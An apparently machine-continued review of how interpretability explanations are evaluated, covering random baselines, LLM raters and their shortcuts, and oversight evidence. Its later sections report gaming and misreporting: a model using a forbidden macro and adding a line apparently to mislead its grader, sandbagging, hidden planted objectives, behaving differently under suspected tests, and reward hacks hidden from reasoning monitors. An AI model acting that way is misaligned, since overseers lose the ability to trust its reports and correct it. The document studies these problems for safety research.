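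### Features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of them. One version was the model before training. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In a third, they randomized the weights in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the model's input.

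The automated interpretability scores covered 100 features from each SAE. A language model judged whether marks in a passage correctly showed where a feature was active, and guessing would score 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped.

In another control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell close to chance, which showed that the language model was not just approving everything. In the randomized models, by contrast, a given word always has the same embedding, even if that embedding is random. An SAE can therefore devote a feature to that word, and an explanation such as "active on the word 'small'" is easy to write and check.

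The main reply to this result is that the features of random models are mostly tied to single tokens, which makes them easy to describe but uninteresting. The examples in Heap and colleagues' paper support this. In the randomized models, the strongest examples for one feature all contain "tasks", and those for another all contain "small". In the trained model, a feature in the eighth layer responds to phrases such as "Economic Development" and "Development Authority".

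The descriptions don't always make this obvious. One random feature's strongest examples all contain "Stark", as in Tony Stark or the town of Starkville, but its description is about people or entities with authority over something. A rater who read only the description might think the model had a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues measured how tied each feature was to particular tokens by calculating the entropy of its activity,

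*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activity in its strongest examples. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy tended to be lower in the randomized models. In the trained model it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

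A feature that responds to arbitrary words has high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Features in the noise control had high entropy and low scores. In the randomized models, scores generally fell as entropy rose. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could capture. The reply is therefore largely right about the features, but it confirms the criticism of the metric, since an average score over 100 features hides this difference.

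A description of a random model's feature can be correct, so these scores are also not a false approval rate. A high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

In some settings, the scores do differ between random and trained models. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated scores differed clearly between the two for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found a similar gap for their smallest model and a narrower one for larger models.

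The size of the SAE might explain this. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAE had 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest, so only the larger SAE had room for a feature per token. But when the researchers varied the SAE from about 12,000 to 98,000 features on a model with 160 million parameters, the results changed little.

The type of data may matter too. Heap and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from chess games when applied to a trained model than to a random one. A useful idea in chess, such as a fork, doesn't correspond to a single token the way "small" does.

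### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction, the pattern of activity that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed.

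According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The three baseline scores come from different baselines. The table shows results for one type of SAE on Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters.

| SAE | Share of variance explained | Accuracy at finding a concept with one feature | Score for editing facts |
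|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Partly random SAEs come notably close to the trained SAE, but none of the baselines matches it on everything. Guessing would score 0.5 for finding a concept, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.72 is larger than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with their baselines over three runs each, across two models and several layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

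The interpretability figure of 0.87 (0.88 in the paper's main text) is for the baseline whose directions stayed near a random start. Those directions are only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. At that angle, the direction is 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it, which training can determine freely.

Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions here, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any given target, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Training can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary true feature, but their calculation concerns an exact match, and a cosine of 0.6 means that training has moved the direction a long way toward its target.

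They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of about 18 degrees and so a cosine of about 0.3 with a target. Accuracy at finding concepts fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They report no interpretability score for this version.

The encoder matters more for interpretability because it determines when a feature is active, which is what the automated score depends on. This baseline's encoder was trained freely, so the random encoder is the more relevant control. Only about 30% of the random encoder's features scored above 0.7, so its average can't have been much above 0.79, even if all of those scored a perfect 1. The score therefore did distinguish a trained SAE from one with a random encoder.

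The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, which gives stronger evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. They generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

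Those percentages understate how well the SAEs did, because the recovered features were nearly all common ones. Given the frequencies in the data, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. But this strengthens the case against variance explained as a metric, since SAEs that captured about half of the activity explained the same share of the variance as one that captured nearly all of it. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

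### Shuffled labels and false positives

A test that intervenes on the model can still give a false positive if its control is too weak. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the real cause of that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. The explanations credited the hint less than 2% of the time in three of the four models tested.

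The models might still have used the hint while writing the explanation. To test this, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in a model's activity that encode which option the hint names. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the variation between versions of a question with different hints. Erasing the activity along these directions changed the model's predictions for the first word of its explanation, but only by 0.28% as much as switching the hint did.

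The hint directions had a larger effect than a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activity, so they would have passed that control. But directions that Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way to shuffled hint labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The remaining 24–39% might depend on the hint, and equals about 0.1% of the effect of switching the hint.

The effect was so small that the experiment is more useful as a lesson about controls than as evidence about explanations. Shuffling removed more than the hint's identity, because it also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the explanations use the hint. A fourth model passed one version of the test, but in that test the real directions produced edits almost three times as large as the shuffled ones, which could explain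 why it passed.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) compare such false positives to the result of a well-known brain-imaging study, in which a standard analysis made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. They point out that heatmaps, probes, SAEs and causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. They argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

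On that view, a single randomized run is not enough, because its score is partly luck. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of outscoring all *m* randomized runs. Researchers would need 19 randomized runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 19 would take nine or ten days.

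## Language models as raters of explanations

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, far more than people could describe or check. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, although people wrote better descriptions. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

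Models also cost much less than human raters. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scoring 100,000 descriptions with an open Llama model, using 100 passages for each, costs between $588 and $676. Oikarinen and colleagues paid online workers about $2.16 per description to label images. At that rate, 100,000 descriptions would cost about $216,000.

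### Three ways to score a description

Suppose the description is "active on names of colours" and the passage is "She painted the old door red".

| Score | What the model does | A right answer here | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on every token | High on "red", zero elsewhere | 0 |
| Detection | Says whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | Yes | 0.5 |
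| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens fit the description | Yes if "red" is marked, no if "door" is | 0.5 |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote each description from five high-activity passages of 64 tokens each, and GPT-3.5 predicted the activity from that description. The test used 640 tokens per feature. A random sample that small would rarely contain a token that strongly activates a rare feature, so half of the test passages came from the most active ones.

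Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "the", but only in legal documents, and its description is just "active on the word 'the'". The description would score well on fuzzing, because "the" is marked in the positive examples and mostly other words are marked in the negative ones. It would score badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the".

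*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With so few descriptions, the differences could be due to chance. Correlations this high suggest that the scores measure much the same thing as people's ratings, but a score that tracks human ratings will also reflect any generosity in them.

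The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing the source of the passages, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the description, or the description's wording. For simulation on a small Pythia model, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random lists would.

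Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable score and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change. They measured reliability as the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features, and for fuzzing this share never exceeded 0.35. The share can be low because the features have similar scores, so a low value doesn't show that an average fuzzing score is wrong.

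### A rule that counts marks

Heap and colleagues showed that a high score need not reflect anything the model under study has learned. It also need not reflect the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well simple rules could do on the same items without any description. The experiment by van der Ben and colleagues could not have found an error that is the same in every setting, because such an error adds no variation.

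Chen's main data were fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. They covered 500 features of GPT-2 small in 1,001 runs, all but one by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run had 20 passages that activate the feature (positives) and five that don't (negatives).

Chen measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives a rater accepts and the share of negatives it rejects. This equals (1 + *H* − *F*)/2, where *H* is the share of positives accepted and *F* is the share of negatives accepted. A rater that always says "yes" gets 80% of a typical run right but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

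The marks reveal the answer because the software places them differently on positives and negatives. On a positive, it marks every token whose activity is at least 30% of the highest in the passage. A negative has no active tokens, so the software marks *n* tokens at random, where *n* is the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark on positives, so negatives usually have more marks.

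Here is a small invented run:

| Passage | Activity of its active tokens | Level needed for a mark | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 10, 2 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Positive 2 | 8, 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Positive 3 | 9 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Positive 4 | 10, 6, 1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Negatives 1 and 2 | none | – | 2 each |

The positives have 2, 2, 1 and 3 active tokens, so *n* is 2. Under Chen's rule, the answer is "yes" unless a passage has exactly *n* marks. This is correct for three of the four positives and both negatives, so the balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. In one of the real runs, every positive had one mark and every negative had two, so the rule was correct for all 25 passages.

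Over all 1,001 runs, negatives averaged 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. The count rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had read the descriptions. The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the scoring software. The reconstruction is convincing because the software also reproduced the stored order of the passages in every run.

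The rule has an advantage over the models because Chen gave it *n*. But a version without *n*, which outputs "yes" for any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in the run, reached 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the models scored 0.844. There were only 27 runs on a second model, Gemma 2, too few to tell whether this version beats the models.

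Simulation data can have similar flaws. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages so that the most active token is usually in the middle. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.73. OpenAI's released data list each neuron's five most active passages first, and predicting activity throughout those five gives 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this shortcut, but 0.160 is still a weak result if just knowing which passages are active gives a higher correlation.

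### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if

*s*(real) > *S* and *s*(shuffled) ≤ *S*,

where *s* is the rater's score with the real or a shuffled explanation, and *S* is the best score of any rule that ignores explanations. Researchers choose the rules in advance, so they may overlook some shortcut. The second condition gives some protection, because a rater that used the overlooked shortcut could do well with a shuffled explanation too.

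The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. This failure isn't evidence that the descriptions are bad, because a rater that read every description carefully could also have scored 0.838, and these items can't distinguish that rater from one that ignored the descriptions.

For a fairer test, Chen cut 488 passages of 64 tokens from web text, with the most active token at a random position. The rater was Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Across 49 features, Jev's simulation scores averaged 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real description scored higher for 46 of them.

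The best fixed-position rule scored 0.015, so Jev met both conditions. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Under a literal reading of the standard, it failed the second condition by 0.004, but that difference is far too small to matter, so the standard needs a margin for chance.

Jev's result also looks less impressive against a stricter baseline. A predictor given the true average activity of each passage, but no information about individual tokens, scored 0.166. Jev did better on 34 of the 49 features, but the difference was not significant after Chen corrected for the number of tests. Jev did well on detection, where there are no marks to count. Its balanced accuracy on 50 features was 0.803 with real descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

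### Levels and rankings

Chen did not find that the models used the count of marks, though they could have. In one test, Chen gave each negative the same marks as one of the positives. The count rule fell to 0.499, but a local copy of the Llama rater still scored about 0.86, which is good evidence that Llama was not counting marks. The test used the real description throughout, so it doesn't show how Llama would have scored with a shuffled one.

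Gemini may have used a different cue. It accepted positives with no mark on the middle token 24 percentage points less often than other positives in the same run. Those passages may have been harder to judge, but the difference for Llama was only about 4 points.

Chen's results cast doubt on whether a score such as 0.84 is high, but they don't show that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen's preplanned test for harm to the rankings found none, but it also found none in any of 200 trials in which Chen had added an artificial cue to half of the features. The cue raised scores without changing their order much, so it is still unclear whether the test could detect a real reordering.

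Chen also checked one published comparison, in which a larger SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and a smaller one 0.73. Removing the cue changed the gap by only 0.004. But in Chen's rerun the larger SAE scored slightly lower even with the original marks, so the small change only weakly supports the published ranking.

### Random descriptions as a check on the score

Researchers can also test a score by giving it descriptions they know to be wrong. *COSY*, which measures how a neuron responds to pictures generated from its description, did this for 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers. The true description of an output neuron is the name of its class, and the wrong descriptions were the names of randomly chosen classes.

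The score is the probability that a synthetic picture activates the neuron more than a picture from a general collection. True descriptions averaged 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The score is therefore low for clearly wrong descriptions. But a random class is usually nothing like the right one, so the check doesn't show whether the score would differ between "coffee mug" and "teacup".

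On neurons without known labels, descriptions from MILAN, a published method, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from random. Descriptions from another method, FALCON, also scored about 0.5. In FALCON's original evaluation, people only chose the best description from several methods, so it could not have shown that FALCON's descriptions scored close to random.

A low score may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a picture. They are also vague enough to fit many images, so a human rater might well approve them.

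### Whether models lean towards "yes"

The Llama rater in Chen's matched-marks test was not generous. It accepted about 75% of the positives and only 3% of the negatives. Braun tested for generosity more generally by asking five models the same questions about English, German and Polish legal texts, each worded in five ways. The neutral wording offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed, didn't agree or disagreed that it was.

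Braun concludes that, in English, models tend to answer "no" regardless of what "no" stands for, which would be unlike human acquiescence bias. Braun finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. In English, the models did choose the first label less often when it became a "yes" answer than in the neutral version. However, the neutral version always listed that label first, so the models may have favoured the first option.

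The evidence from the "disagree" questions is weaker still. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the models had chosen the second label. But "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first label. If GPT-4o were consistent, it would have answered "no" as often as it had chosen the first label, but it chose that label 2,129 times and answered "no" only 1,476 times. Compared with their first-label counts, all five models said "no" too rarely.

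Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids the need for the neutral version. Hill and Roberts's method calculates the lean towards "yes" by adding the two shares of "yes" answers, subtracting 100%, and halving the result. The table is calculated from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Lean towards "yes", in points |
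|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes" at least as much as people typically do. On the same measure, all five leaned towards "yes" in Polish, and results in German were mixed. The models may have misread the "disagree" questions, which would look the same as acquiescence. Braun also used only one wording for each version, and newer models may behave differently. The study is good evidence that wording changes models' answers, but it doesn't establish that their bias is the opposite of people's.

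A rater bias that adds equally to positives and negatives cancels out in balanced accuracy but not in an average rating, which most studies use when models judge explanations written for people.

### People and models rating the same explanations

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had 216 people and 14 language models rate explanations of film recommendations. The recommendations came from a system that links a new film to one the user has seen, for example through a shared genre. A language model wrote the explanations from different amounts of information. It received the actual link for the factual baseline, but for another version it had no information about the user's tastes or how the system worked, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

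On a five-point scale, people rated the invented explanations 3.63 on average and the factual ones 3.12. The models rated them 3.55 and 2.61. Both therefore preferred explanations that could not have been true, and the models' preference was stronger.

Length may be part of the reason. The factual explanations were the shortest of the 18 versions, at about 28 words, and both people and models rated longer explanations higher. Raters also had little chance of spotting the inventions, because they were judging recommendations for someone else, and the models' instructions listed only three of the films that person had watched. A fairer comparison would give the factual explanations the same length and style as the invented ones.

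Wardatzky and colleagues found that people barely agreed with one another when rating explanations, so a model can't agree closely with all of them. Larger models came closer to the human ratings than smaller ones. The researchers suggest using models to shorten a long list of explanations before people rate those that remain. That would save money, but in this study both people and models would have kept the invented explanations and dropped the factual ones.

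*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared human and model judges on explanations of how a classifier identified iris flowers. It concludes that models can give subjective ratings but can't yet replace people.

Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, are more optimistic. They compared GPT-5.4 with 48 people who rated explanations of a model that predicts which customers will leave a phone company. GPT-5.4's average ratings and people's had a rank correlation of 0.69. But the correlation was based on only 32 pairs of ratings, from four explanations rated on eight qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to rate clarity higher than transparency, the correlation can be high even if they disagree about which explanation is better.

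For individual qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for how well an explanation supports action. Each correlation is based on four explanations, and two raters ranking them at random would agree perfectly one time in 24. Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory.

In their larger experiment, GPT-5.4 made about 10,000 text-only evaluations, with instructions that named the method behind each explanation. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. For SHAP and LIME, those ratings had almost no relation to the results of a faithfulness test that removes the top-ranked features (a rank correlation of −0.13). GPT-5.4 may therefore have based its ratings on the methods' reputations. None of the explanations was random, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5.4 would have rated random importance scores labelled "SHAP".

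## What ratings are worth as evidence for overseeing AI

AI developers use explanations as evidence about whether a new model is safe. They publish some of this evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

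### Explanations in system cards and audits

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses three kinds of tool to study misbehaviour: emotion vectors (directions in the model's activity that researchers associate with emotions), SAE features, and activation verbalizers (language models that describe another model's activity in words).

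*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) retells one episode from the card. Mythos Preview was instructed to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it meant the line to mislead a grader, although it never wrote down that intention. The descriptions may well be right, but anyone who has just read that line of code would find almost any description that mentions deception convincing.

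Peiris gives two hypotheses that both fit the card's published results on emotion vectors, and adds that the card doesn't report results from its two main sets of tools together for the most important episodes.

Another difficulty is the choice of examples. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo described a cybersecurity test in which Mythos Preview produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning in a single attempt. That is roughly 75 million words, or more than two years of full-time reading, so any passage a reader sees is a tiny selection.

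*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the same card, describes a program that flags training transcripts in which a feature's activity reaches the 99th percentile. This rule will flag some transcripts whatever the feature represents. To check whether the flagged transcripts are unusually bad, reviewers could read them mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which are which.

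Outside auditors may soon have to judge this kind of evidence. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Those standards could require auditors to check which baseline each explanation was compared with.

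### Features with alarming names

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* mentions a feature of the Llama 3.3 70B model with the automatic label "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". The label sounds like sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. But a feature that responds to stories about card sharps could get the same label without affecting how the model itself takes tests.

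A better test is steering, in which researchers turn a feature up or down and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers first measured how Llama scored on 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It got 58.6% right with an ordinary prompt and 15.6% with a prompt to sandbag. If steering raised the sandbagging model's score to 25%, it might only have made its answers random, because each question has four options. The post suggests checking whether steering features related to deception or evaluation works better than steering random ones.

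According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and that features related to evaluations, including one about AI safety, became active more often. Before Anthropic released the model, they steered it along these features. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress such features, it may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

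But steering can damage a model. In a 2024 study, Anthropic tried steering strengths from −20 to 20 and found that the model's abilities deteriorated significantly outside −5 to 5. Researchers can check whether damage explains a change in behaviour by steering with random features at the same strength. If only the chosen features change the behaviour, general damage is an unlikely cause.

Random features may be too weak a baseline, because many are barely related to the task. For a feature labelled "AI safety", features about exams or fiction would be a stricter comparison, since they could also change how the model interprets the prompt.

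### What descriptions of activity add to the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an activation verbalizer reveals more than the text the target model was reading. The study used two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activity from one token into a second copy of the model, which completes a prompt. LIT trains the second copy to answer questions about the activity from every token. The questions covered simple facts, such as a country's currency.

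As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model that had no access to the target's activity.

| What the answering model had | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activity, through LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activity, through Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The model did as well on the text alone as LIT did, so LIT's 0.64 is not good evidence that it can read a model's knowledge. Despite the similar averages, LIT on Llama was significantly better than the baseline on two of the six kinds of question and significantly worse on one.

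LIT never saw the text, so the tie doesn't show that it ignored the activity. It may have recovered the text from the activity and then answered from its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activity in one layer. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, with an average accuracy of 0.64.

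In a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained only the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food or sport. The verbalizer could therefore get these facts right only from the target's activity. In later versions, they trained both models on such facts, or only the verbalizer. The last two rows of the table are averages over six attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | Accuracy with LIT | Accuracy with Patchscopes |
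|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizers did about as well when the target had no information about these people as when it had the facts, so they evidently matched the names to attributes they had already learned. The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret, partly because that version had more possible answers. A probe trained directly on the activity was right only about 25% of the time on the easier version, so the activity may have contained little information for any method to find. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models and acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

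### Controls for a newer kind of description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a different method called the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model describes the target's activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require every statement to be true. The researchers found that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate. They also acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track the descriptions' quality during training.

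They used NLAs to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response, and a grader flagged the transcript if any of the 50 showed awareness of being evaluated. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test.

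The baseline was ordinary use, represented by 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions. The grader flagged 2 of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. This was a more informative check than the grader's 97% agreement with two of the researchers on 186 descriptions. If the grader wrongly saw awareness in a random 3% of descriptions, it would flag about 78% of all transcripts, because it has 50 chances to make that error in each one. The coding sessions show that it didn't make errors of that kind. But with only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in ordinary use runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly higher than in ordinary use.

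Ordinary use is also a poor control for the content of the prompts. An NLA's explanation may mention a test because the prompt looks like one, even if the model hadn't identified it as a test. The researchers partly addressed this by adding or subtracting a direction they had linked to evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations they tried, the explanations indicated more awareness when the researchers added the direction and less when they subtracted it. The prompts stayed the same, so their appearance can't explain the change. However, the researchers inserted the direction themselves, and evaluation awareness that arises without intervention may not look similar.

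The researchers ran a random-vector control in a separate experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The NLA's description mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead, and every answer was still a number.

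This makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have had the same effect. It is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because the added vector came from the difference between two texts. Swapping the same words in a description of some other token might produce a similar vector, which a test with a shuffled description would check.

### Searching for a planted objective

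When someone knows the right answer, they can check an auditor's explanation against it instead of relying on plausibility. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up such a case by training a model to pursue a hidden objective. Teams then tried to find the objective, some with access to the model's internals and some without.

The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was first trained on fake documents describing a supposed Oxford study, which found that the reward models used to train chatbots share 52 strange preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier audits of this model depended on access to the training data. An auditor's success with this model therefore can't simply be credited to information from its internals.

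Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same problem to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different sets of tools. The agent's report counted as a success only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. The agent sometimes succeeded without any training data when it could use an NLA and talk to the model. SAEs, which had done poorly against random baselines in other work, didn't reliably help in any combination of tools. When the agent could search the early training data that contained the fake documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

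This is much better evidence than a rating, because the comparison shows that the NLA helped agents find something true that conversation alone didn't reliably reveal. But it doesn't show where the clue came from. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the Oxford study too, and Li and colleagues found that a verbalizer can output information it learned itself even when the target model lacks it. Researchers could test this by feeding activity from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 into the same NLA and counting how often it still mentions biased reward models. The source of the clue may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it matters to anyone who uses an NLA to read a model's internal state at a particular moment.

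The grading could also have favoured the NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric from earlier work. The researchers had added a clause that credits evidence from the model's internals, because the old rubric gave such evidence too little credit. But an NLA writes the kind of sentence that the clause rewards. Giving some agents shuffled descriptions would show how often persuasive text is enough to pass.

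The researchers also knew which layer to train the NLA on, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention the concept. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

### Reasoning that improves only in appearance

A reasoning trace needs no verbalizer, but training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small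 and not part of any production model.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the characteristics of solutions that Google associates with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

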